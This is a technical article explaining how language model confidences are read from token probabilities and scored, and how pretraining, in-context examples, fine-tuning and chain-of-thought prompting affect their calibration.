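# Calibration of language model token probabilities under in-context learning, fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting

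## Reading a confidence from token probabilities and scoring it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gives the token "B" a probability of 0.8 after a multiple-choice question, it is natural to take 0.8 as the model's confidence that B is the answer. This reading is correct if the model is calibrated, meaning that 80% of all answers that get a confidence of 0.8 are right.

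Base models, which have only been pretrained on large amounts of text, are often close to calibrated. Most people instead use models that have been trained further to act as assistants, often with solved examples in the prompt or reasoning before the answer. Further training, solved examples and reasoning can each make a model overconfident, meaning that its probabilities exceed the rate at which its answers are right, although some measurements show the opposite. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and found no calibration results for any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers studying models whose weights anyone can download. These researchers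 choose how to read a confidence and how to score it, and their choices affect the results considerably.

### Logits, temperature and logprobs

The last layer of the network outputs one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the denominator makes the terms sum to 1. $T$ is the temperature, which equals 1 unless someone changes it. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At $T=1$, a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

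Suppose the tokens A, B, C and D have logits 5, 3, 2 and 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. At $T=2$ they flatten to 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, and at $T=0.5$ A's probability rises to 0.98. Temperature changes the confidence in A but not the order of the tokens, so A remains the top answer. A single fitted temperature can therefore correct for overconfidence.

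Many programming interfaces return the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the logprob. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, a probability of 0.5 has −0.69, and 0.01 has −4.6. The logprob of a string of several tokens is the sum of the tokens' logprobs, which is simpler than multiplying their probabilities. OpenAI's developer recipe *Using logprobs* (2023) includes a classifier that sorts headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the token "Art" had a logprob of −0.028, a probability of 97.2%, and "Sports" had −4.278, or 1.4%. The interface in that recipe returns at most the five most probable tokens at each position. If an option is not among the five, the user knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the fifth token.

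### Taking the confidence from the answer token

For a four-option question, the usual prompt lists the options under the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". The researcher runs the model once and reads the probability of each of the four letters as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer, and its probability as the model's confidence. The method suits multiple choice because a single token is the entire response, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method with "Yes" and "No" for tasks with two possible answers.

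The four letters rarely take up all the probability. If A has 0.48, B 0.08, C 0.03 and D 0.01, the other 0.40 lies on tokens such as "The" or a line break. The raw confidence in A is then 0.48. Dividing it by the letters' total of 0.60 gives 0.80, the probability of A given that the reply starts with one of the four letters. Applying the softmax to the four logits alone gives the same result. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how models split such prompts into tokens, computes its confidences this way. Renormalising makes sense when the aim is to measure the model's knowledge, because the raw figure mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the format. But it also hides how unlikely the model is to reply with a letter at all. The renormalised confidence in A could be 0.80 even if the four letters together had only 2% of the probability.

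In most vocabularies, "D" and "D" with a space before it are separate tokens with separate logits, and published studies differ in which one they read. *Mind the Gap* compared the two for 15 models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Reading the token that includes the space raised accuracy for every model and lowered the calibration error for 12 of the 15. For the base model Gemma 3 4B, this change alone raised accuracy from 56.3% to 58.0% and lowered the expected calibration error (defined below) from 0.074 to 0.017.

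### Long labels, and replies that open with "Sure"

Letters are convenient because each is one token. Category names often are not. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each extra token multiplies a label's probability by a factor below 1, which puts long labels at a disadvantage whatever the text is about. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports this bias in Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the short labels "Health" and "Sports" far too often when sorting questions into topics.

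The common remedy is to take the $n$-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this introduces a bias towards labels whose later tokens are easy to predict. For example, if "Health" has probability 0.45 and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities 0.40, 0.95 and 0.99, the product for the longer label is 0.38, so "Health" scores higher. The geometric mean for the longer label is 0.72, so "Health" now scores lower, because the two near-certain tokens raise the mean. The two scores also add up to more than 1, so they are no longer probabilities of competing answers. In the same experiment, length normalisation led the model to over-predict "Business & Finance". Using only the first token avoids combining probabilities but fails when labels begin with the same token, as "very positive" and "very negative" do.

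Chat models raise a different problem, since they tend to open with a polite phrase. If a reply starts with "Sure" or a refusal, the ranking of A to D at the first token may have little to do with the letter the model goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token choice differs from the written answer in six chat models on MMLU, when the models were told to give only a single letter. For Llama 2 7B Chat the two differed on 51.4% of the questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written text. For Mixtral 8x7B they differed on 9.0%, and the two accuracies were almost equal. Llama 2 7B Chat also refused every question in the MMLU subject on moral scenarios, where a first-token reading would still have produced an answer and a confidence. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Gemma 7B Instruct had an accuracy of 30.2%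 by first token and 50.8% by text.

These models are old, and the mismatch shrank with size within the Llama 2 family, so current assistants may well have lower rates. But the confidence attached to an answer the model would not have given does not measure calibration. Researchers avoid this problem by starting the assistant's turn with "Answer:", so that a letter is the natural next token, or by letting the model reply freely and reading the probability at the position where the letter appears.

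### In-context learning, fine-tuning and chain of thought

In-context learning adapts a model without changing its weights. The prompt contains solved examples followed by the new question, and the model continues the pattern. The setting is called $k$-shot when there are $k$ examples and zero-shot when there are none.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights by continuing training on prompts paired with the desired answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. The data can be a few hundred labelled examples of one task or a broad collection of instructions and good replies. In the broad case, SFT is usually the first step of instruction tuning, the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant.

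Preference training uses comparisons between replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's judgments, then trains the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a check on the final answer, such as whether a number matches the solution or a program passes its tests. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more probable.

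A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, because the prompt asks for it, because the examples in the prompt contain it, or because of its training. The probability of an answer token such as "B" is then conditional on that reasoning, which may already contain an argument for B.

### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the right answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if

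$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This is a statement about groups of answers. A single answer with confidence 0.8 is right or wrong, and neither outcome proves the 0.8 mistaken. It also depends on the questions: a model may be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on law. (Some papers on in-context learning use "calibration" for something else, the removal of a model's built-in preference for certain labels in order to raise accuracy.)

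To test calibration on real data, researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and compute each bin's accuracy and its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers $|B_m|$ in each bin:

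$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.95, and 48 of those answers are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.65, and 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 48/60 = 0.80, a gap of 0.15. In the second it is 24/40 = 0.60, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. Since confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, 0.11 is also the difference between the average confidence, 0.83, and the overall accuracy, 0.72.

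ECE does not measure whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.72 and got 72 right would have an ECE of 0, but its confidences would not help a user decide which answers to check. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the measure, gives the similar example of a classifier that always outputs "cat" with confidence 0.7, which has an ECE of 0 on a set of animal pictures that is 70% cats. Many studies therefore report two further measures.

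The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected score is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. It depends on both calibration and how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

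Discrimination is that separation on its own, and its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a right answer, picked at random, has a higher confidence than a wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} > \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}})$$

Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences enters. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in their position paper, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUROC. For the 100 answers above, three ways of assigning confidence give these scores:

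| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 (original) | 0.11 | 0.2065 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 (corrected) | 0 | 0.1920 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 and 0.72 (constant) | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.50 |

The corrected version fixes the calibration without changing discrimination. The constant version also has an ECE of 0 but loses all discrimination.

### Three warnings about ECE

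ECE depends partly on accuracy. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$, and its accuracy $a$ is lower than $q$, then its ECE is $q - a$. Two models that are both 99% confident about everything, one right 60% of the time and the other 90%, have ECEs of 0.39 and 0.09, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. At a confidence of exactly 1, ECE and Brier score both equal the error rate, and *Truth in Contrast* (2026), a paper on checking facts with model likelihoods, reports them "only for completeness" for a method that outputs bare verdicts. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the effect in practice. Across 40 comparisons between models, a larger lead in accuracy went with a larger advantage in ECE (a correlation of −0.67). They then compared models only on questions that both had answered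 correctly or both had missed, which kept a median of 78% of the questions. On these, the model with the better raw calibration score was often the worse calibrated one. Their confidences came from asking the models or sampling them repeatedly, but the same algebra applies to answer-token probabilities.

Post-training usually raises accuracy, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. An increase in ECE despite higher accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of growing overconfidence than the size of the increase alone would indicate. A decrease may come entirely from the higher accuracy, with no improvement in the confidences.

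Studies also differ in what they count as a prediction. Most score one confidence per question, that of the top answer. Others treat each of the four options as a separate prediction, so that a probability of 0.02 on option C is a forecast that C is right 2% of the time. The second method dilutes the error. For a model that is always certain, a question with $K$ options contributes one prediction at confidence 1, which is right with frequency $a$, and $K-1$ predictions at confidence 0, which turn out right with frequency $(1-a)/(K-1)$ each. The ECE comes to

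$$\frac{1}{K}(1-a) + \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{1-a}{K-1} = \frac{2(1-a)}{K}$$

With four options this is half of the $1-a$ that top-answer scoring gives.

Published ECEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B on MMLU differ by a factor of about two. *Mind the Gap* reports 0.20, at 57% accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports 0.38 without the chat format, at 57% accuracy, and 0.42 with it, at 58%. The scoring method could account for nearly the whole difference, because an always-certain model with 58% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.42 if only its top answers were scored and 0.21 if all four options were. The papers' descriptions of their methods contradict this explanation, since *Mind the Gap* defines ECE over the predicted answer and the 2026 paper describes scoring all four options. But the 2026 figures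 look like top-answer scores. The ECE and Brier score for the chat format, 0.421 and 0.416, are almost equal to the error rate of 0.419, and scoring all options would have roughly halved them. Since the cause is uncertain, it is safer to compare models within one of these papers than across the two.

ECE also depends on the bins. Wide bins let errors cancel. If 32 of the 40 less confident answers in the worked example were right, that group would be underconfident by 0.15, the other would still be overconfident by 0.15, and the ECE with separate bins would be 0.15. With all 100 answers in one bin, accuracy would be 0.80 and average confidence 0.83, for an ECE of 0.03. Narrow bins can inflate the ECE, because a bin with five answers will show a gap by luck. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, binning can hide error but never add it. On a finite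 test set, the estimate can be too high or too low, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

Computing ECE without bins does not help, because the exact ECE can change sharply when confidences barely change. If 100 answers all have confidence 0.5 and half are right, the ECE is 0. Moving the right answers to 0.501 and the wrong ones to 0.499 raises it to about 0.5. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a weighted average at each confidence level. Answers with nearby confidences get more weight than distant ones, and the data determine how quickly the weight falls with distance. The result changes only gradually when the confidences do. On one set of predictions that they plot, ordinary ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the smoothed version is 0.138. Nakkiran and colleagues use the smoothed measure for language models,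 whereas Zhang and colleagues use ten bins, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between their figures may come from the choice of measure.

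## Why next-token pretraining gives calibrated probabilities

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token, averaged over a very large amount of text. Base models are often calibrated even though this procedure never explicitly compares their confidence with their accuracy. The explanation starts with the shape of the loss.

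### The loss is lowest at the true frequency

Suppose that at many places in the text a model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.7 and the token "C" the remaining 0.3, and that "B" comes next in 60% of those places. When "B" comes next, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 nats (a nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm). When "C" comes next, the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.204. The expected loss is

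$$0.6 \times 0.357 + 0.4 \times 1.204 = 0.696$$

If the model gave "B" a probability of 0.6 instead, the expected loss would be 0.673 nats, which is 0.023 nats lower. This reduction would come entirely from matching the probability to the frequency, since the model would be no better at telling the two kinds of place apart.

The same holds for any frequency $a$. If the model gives "B" the probability $q$, its expected loss and the slope of that loss are

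$$L(q) = -a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-a}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative while $q$ is below $a$ and positive once $q$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $q = a$. Moving $q$ away from $a$ in either direction raises the loss, and extreme overconfidence raises it most. With $a = 0.6$, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693, 0.9 gives 0.984 and 0.99 gives 1.848. Training acts on the logits, and the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the two logits is simply $q - a$, the calibration gap.

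This loss, called the log loss, is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Both are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability achieves the best expected score.

### When a low loss implies calibration

No real model reaches the true probabilities of text, so the argument so far is incomplete. A model can even reach the lowest loss it can and still be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data with two classes. In its example, the classes are equally common, with values spread evenly from −3 to 1 in class 0 and from −1 to 3 in class 1. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The fitted curve rises between −1 and 1, where the true probability is constant, so its predictions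 there are wrong. Always predicting 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so training moves away from it.

Logistic regression can't correct its own outputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions would lower a strictly proper loss. If predictions of 0.7 come true 70% of the time, 0.7 already gives that group the lowest loss. If they come true 60% of the time, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss. This condition is much weaker than having the best possible predictions, since always predicting 0.5 also meets it when the event happens half the time.

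A deep network, unlike a logistic regression, can represent such a correction with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest that a large, well-trained network will usually have made the correction already, because otherwise training could still easily reduce the loss. They note that this argument applies to the loss on new data. The overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 had been fitted closely to small datasets, and their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Language models mostly train on huge datasets, where the two losses are nearly the same.

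*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a weaker conclusion with an even simpler adjustment. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every text above some probability threshold by a factor $s$, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss has the same size as the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. If the shares differ, some other value of $s$ would lower the loss, so a model that can learn this factor should end up with a small difference. This checks calibration at only one threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of confidences.

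### From the next token to a right answer

The calibration described above is about whether a token comes next. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this differs from whether an answer is true, because a false statement can be a very plausible continuation. If people who write about a question usually repeat a popular mistake, a perfectly calibrated model gives that mistake a high probability. Its confidence matches its accuracy only on questions where the corresponding text is mostly right.

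Kalai and colleagues show that calibration makes some errors unavoidable for a base model that always tries to answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. A calibrated model would have low confidence in each of those dates but still produce them.

Another difficulty is that most answers can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability gives its confidence in the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues group replies that have the same meaning. They take the most probable group as the model's answer and the total probability of the replies in that group as its confidence.

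Pretraining contains no such grouping, so it is surprising that calibration of this kind should appear at all. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose extends the argument about easy corrections. Suppose that on all questions where a model has a confidence of 0.7, the top answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every phrasing of its top answer less probable on those questions. But it writes one token at a time, so it has to spread this change over its next-token probabilities, beginning with the first. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the rule:

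$$p_{\text{new}}(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \cdot \bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\, g_i\,\bigr]$$

Here $z_i$ is a candidate for the next token, $z_{<i}$ stands for the question and the reply so far, and $\tau$ sets the size of the correction. The quantity $g_i$ is the probability that the reply will end up in the top group if $z_i$ comes next.

For the Australian question, suppose the first token is "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "It" with 0.4 and "Sydney" with 0.2, and that replies starting with "It" name Canberra three times out of four. The confidence in Canberra is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7. Lowering it to 0.6 requires $e^{\tau}$ to be 0.643. The rule then multiplies the probability of "Canberra" by 0.643, "It" by 0.732 and "Sydney" by 1. After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.343, 0.390 and 0.267. Replies starting with "It" now name Canberra 65.9% of the time, and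 the total for Canberra is 0.6.

To apply the rule, the model must estimate $g_i$ before it writes anything. This requires estimating how likely it is to give each of its own answers, but not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. A model can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city. This is much less plausible for a mathematics problem that takes ten lines of working, because the model cannot predict in advance which answer the working will produce.

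### Which steps have proofs

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no correction of the kind just described would lower its loss. They also prove a version for approximately calibrated models, which implies that if no such correction can lower the pretraining loss by more than $g$ nats per answer, the ECE, computed without bins, is at most $\sqrt{g/2}$. In the example at the start of this section, a correction could lower the loss by at most 0.0226 nats, which limits the ECE to 0.106, and the actual ECE was 0.1.

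The rule for next-token probabilities also has a proof. It shows that a model that can compute $g_i$ needs only a small addition to represent the correction, but not that training will produce that addition.

This explanation assumes that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn. The closest theorem, from *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), applies to networks whose loss is nearly the lowest possible for their size. For all but a limited number of sizes, such a network is approximately calibrated, even within any sufficiently large subgroup of cases that a smaller network can identify. The theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods developers use to train networks, and nobody knows how close a given language model is to the lowest loss for its size. The full explanation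 is therefore a conjecture, supported mainly by experiments.

### Agreement across 50 samples

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used up to 10,000 open-ended questions from each of four sets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models).

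Every prompt contained five solved examples, which set the style of the reply: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought. They used chains of thought only for mathematics. For each question they sampled 50 replies at temperature 1 and extracted the final answers, using simple text matching for most of the mathematics and a separate language model for the rest. They took the most common answer as the model's answer and its share of the 50 replies as the confidence. If 35 replies named Canberra, the confidence was 0.7.

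This is agreement across samples, and it can differ greatly from the probability of an answer token. In the Australian example, the agreement is about 0.7, but the first token "Canberra" has a probability of 0.4. Agreement is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.065 for 50 samples and a true value of 0.7.

Nearly all base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration did not differ significantly with model size, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others. Phrasing also had little effect, which fits the idea that calibration depends on the model's distribution over answers.

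Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated, typically towards overconfidence. Most had been through several kinds of training, so this comparison alone does not show the cause. The Mistral 7B line is more informative because it includes the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions, and a version that then went through DPO. The base and SFT versions, both trained with the log loss, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This matches the theory's prediction, although it is only one line of models. The paper's November 2025 abstract attributed the damage to reinforcement learning, but in the conference version Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to instruction-tuning procedures in general.

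Chains of thought also disturbed calibration, but in base models the error was underconfidence. On GSM8K the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, yet its share was often far below 100%. If 30 of 50 solutions arrive at the same number, the confidence is 0.6, even if such numbers turn out to be right nearly every time. The confidence is too low for the result of the vote. It is about right for one solution picked at random, which would be correct 60% of the time. Someone who samples only once would therefore not see the same underconfidence. Instruction-tuned models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Base models that gave their answers to the same mathematics problems immediately were calibrated, so the subject was not the cause. (An answer token that comes after the reasoning behaves differently again and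 tends to become near certain, which a later section explains.)

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly, using five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a small set of extra trainable weights (a LoRA adapter) and trained the adapter to produce the model's own final answers to GSM8K questions immediately, each as often as the model did. For chains of thought, this meant skipping the reasoning. Testing all three answer styles on each model gave 15 cases. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter could imitate its answers closely. Imitation and calibration were both poor for chains of thought and for the smallest model answering in sentences. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle it could predict calibration on questions that nobody has graded. But 15 cases from one model family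 and one question set are limited evidence, and the chains of thought account for much of the pattern.

### Single answer tokens in base models

The theory is much simpler for a multiple-choice question with lettered options, because the next-token probabilities the model already computes are its distribution over answers. The model therefore does not have to predict its own answer in advance.

The classic measurements predate the theory. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, on BIG-bench (a large collection of varied tasks), MMLU and three other sets. The larger models were well calibrated on all five when the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model only had to give a letter. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen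 option in full, and when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and including 20 solved examples in the prompt did not correct this bias.

On BIG-bench, calibration was typically good without examples and improved further with five. Examples mattered more when Kadavath and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true. Without examples, the probability of "True" was usually near 50%, whatever the quality of the answer, and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated. The examples mainly moved the probabilities to the right level and improved discrimination comparatively little. These results helped establish the view that examples improve calibration, but they don't show what happens with only one or two examples, and the models are now more than four years old.

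In almost all of these tests, calibration also improved with model size, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend. The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence. A small model may handle the format of lettered options badly and still have a calibrated distribution over the answers it would write in its own words.

### Where the argument stops

The theory covers confidence in the top answer but not the full distribution over all possible answers, because the set of corrections needed for the full distribution is too large for a model to learn. Long texts are another exception. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured base models' average uncertainty at each token as they wrote up to 1,024 tokens, and compared it with their loss on human text. The two should be equal, but the uncertainty rose as the text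 grew longer. In pretraining, a model always continues human text, while in use it continues its own, including its mistakes. Larger models were hardly better. Under the fitted trend for encyclopedia articles and stories, making a model ten times as large reduces the error by only about 11%.

The theory also requires that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text, but developers don't pretrain models on trivia questions alone. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data are so broad that a model behaves as if it had trained on each familiar kind of question, and that it can also tell the kinds apart. If it couldn't, overconfidence on one kind could cancel underconfidence on another. Training does not correct miscalibration on prompts unlike anything in the training data, because that miscalibration never raised the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues would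 not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues had already found good calibration on it with lettered options, perhaps because lettered questions resemble exams, and the exam answers in the training text are mostly right.

Finally, the argument depends on the log loss. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on new and often much smaller data, where the training loss can again be a poor guide to the loss on new questions. Preference training and reinforcement learning replace the log loss. If a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "B" is right 60% of the time, then giving "B" the probability $q$ earns $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$ points on average. This average is highest at $q = 1$, not at the calibrated value of 0.6. A model trained this way may still be calibrated, but the theory gives no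 reason to expect it.

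## How calibration error moves as examples are added to the prompt

Pretraining calibrates a base model only on familiar kinds of text, and a labelled film review followed by an unlabelled one is not very common. The improvement that Kadavath and colleagues saw with 5 or 20 examples in the prompt may not appear with only one or two.

### The first example can raise the error

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA base models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, on prompts with zero to eight examples, repeating each test ten times. Their main finding was that calibration error often rises with the first examples and falls again as more are added. Their paper also covers the effects of fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting on calibration.

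LLaMA 30B shows this on SST-2, where the task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Without examples, its accuracy was 0.607 and its ECE was 0.083. One example raised the accuracy to 0.930 but nearly doubled the ECE to 0.163. With eight examples, the ECE fell back to 0.080. On CB, a test of whether a passage commits its speaker to a given claim, the ECE rose from 0.069 without examples to 0.312, then fell to 0.181 with eight, which was still worse than with none. AGNews, where the task is to identify the topic of a news story, does not fit the pattern, as the ECE fell from 0.261 without examples to 0.043 with eight.

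Calibration error can rise and then fall like this when confidence and accuracy increase at different speeds. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.60 without examples. With one example, it learns which labels to use, and its confidence jumps to 0.92 while its accuracy reaches only 0.70. With seven more, its accuracy rises to 0.88 and its confidence stays the same. If the gap between confidence and accuracy has the same sign in every bin at each stage, the ECE goes from 0.05 to 0.22 and then to 0.04.

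In this invented case the model with one example is overconfident, and it is tempting to read the SST-2 result in the same way. The published numbers rule that out. ECE adds up the gaps in overconfident bins and the gaps in underconfident bins. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, the gap in an overconfident bin is at most that bin's error rate, so all the overconfident bins together can contribute no more than the model's overall error rate:

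$$\text{overconfident part of ECE} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy} \;=\; 1 - 0.930 \;=\; 0.070$$

At least 0.093 of the 0.163 must therefore have come from underconfidence. By the same reasoning, the average confidence was between 0.77 and 0.91, below the accuracy of 0.93. One example made LLaMA 30B much better at the task, but its average confidence did not rise enough to match its accuracy.

LLaMA 30B's probabilities were probably also more useful with one example than with none, despite the higher ECE. Without examples, its ECE was low, but its accuracy was not far above chance on a two-way choice. A hypothetical model that is right 60.7% of the time and always 60.7% confident has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.239. One that is right 93% of the time and always 76.7% confident has an ECE of 0.163, the same as LLaMA 30B with one example, but a much lower Brier score of 0.092.

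The observed pattern also depends on which numbers of examples a study tests. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only zero and eight examples, SST-2 would have shown almost no change, AGNews a large improvement and CB a clear deterioration. This may explain part of the difference between their results and those of Kadavath and colleagues, although the models, tasks and answer formats also differed. The exact values for SST-2 and CB are somewhat uncertain, because another table in Zhang and colleagues' paper gives conflicting ECEs for both tasks.

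### Confidence from a repeated example

Zhang and colleagues also recorded LLaMA 30B's confidence separately from its accuracy. Its confidence jumped when the prompt went from no examples to one. A single example shows which words count as answers and where they go, so the model can put its probability on those words whether or not it has become better at choosing between them. One example can hardly teach it how to judge film reviews or sort the news.

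Zhang and colleagues tested how much the content of the examples matters by comparing prompts built from distinct examples with prompts that repeated a single one. Repeating only the example's text, with its label given once at the end, did not help. Repeating the text and label together made the model more certain and more accurate, but accuracy also depended on the variety of the examples.

Repeating an example in the prompt adds no information about the task, so it gives a human reader no reason to be more certain about the next answer. But a language model predicts how a text continues, and a text that has used the same format several times will very probably use it again. The repeated labels can therefore make the model more certain about the form of the answer, and some of that certainty can show up as confidence in a particular label. Repetition is an artificial case, but ordinary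 examples also affect the model's certainty about both the format and the task, and ECE alone does not separate these effects.

### Models with further training, and examples with explanations

According to the study's abstract, fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting can also lead to miscalibration. The evidence for both effects is weaker than for that of the number of examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested three fine-tuned assistants. Alpaca is a LLaMA model that a Stanford group trained with SFT on instructions and replies written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna went through SFT on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Meta's LLaMA2-Chat went through SFT and then RLHF. In the detailed results for prompts with examples, these models mostly had a lower ECE than the base model Llama 2 7B on SST-2 and CB and a higher one on AGNews. These results support the claim that fine-tuning can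 harm calibration on only one of the three tasks.

Even this comparison is only partly fair. The 7B version of LLaMA2-Chat was trained from Llama 2 7B, but Alpaca was trained from the first generation of LLaMA, so any difference between Alpaca and Llama 2 7B includes the difference between their base models. The lower ECEs could also come from higher accuracy, for the reason given earlier. A cleaner test would apply one training stage at a time to a single base model and compare the versions on the same prompts.

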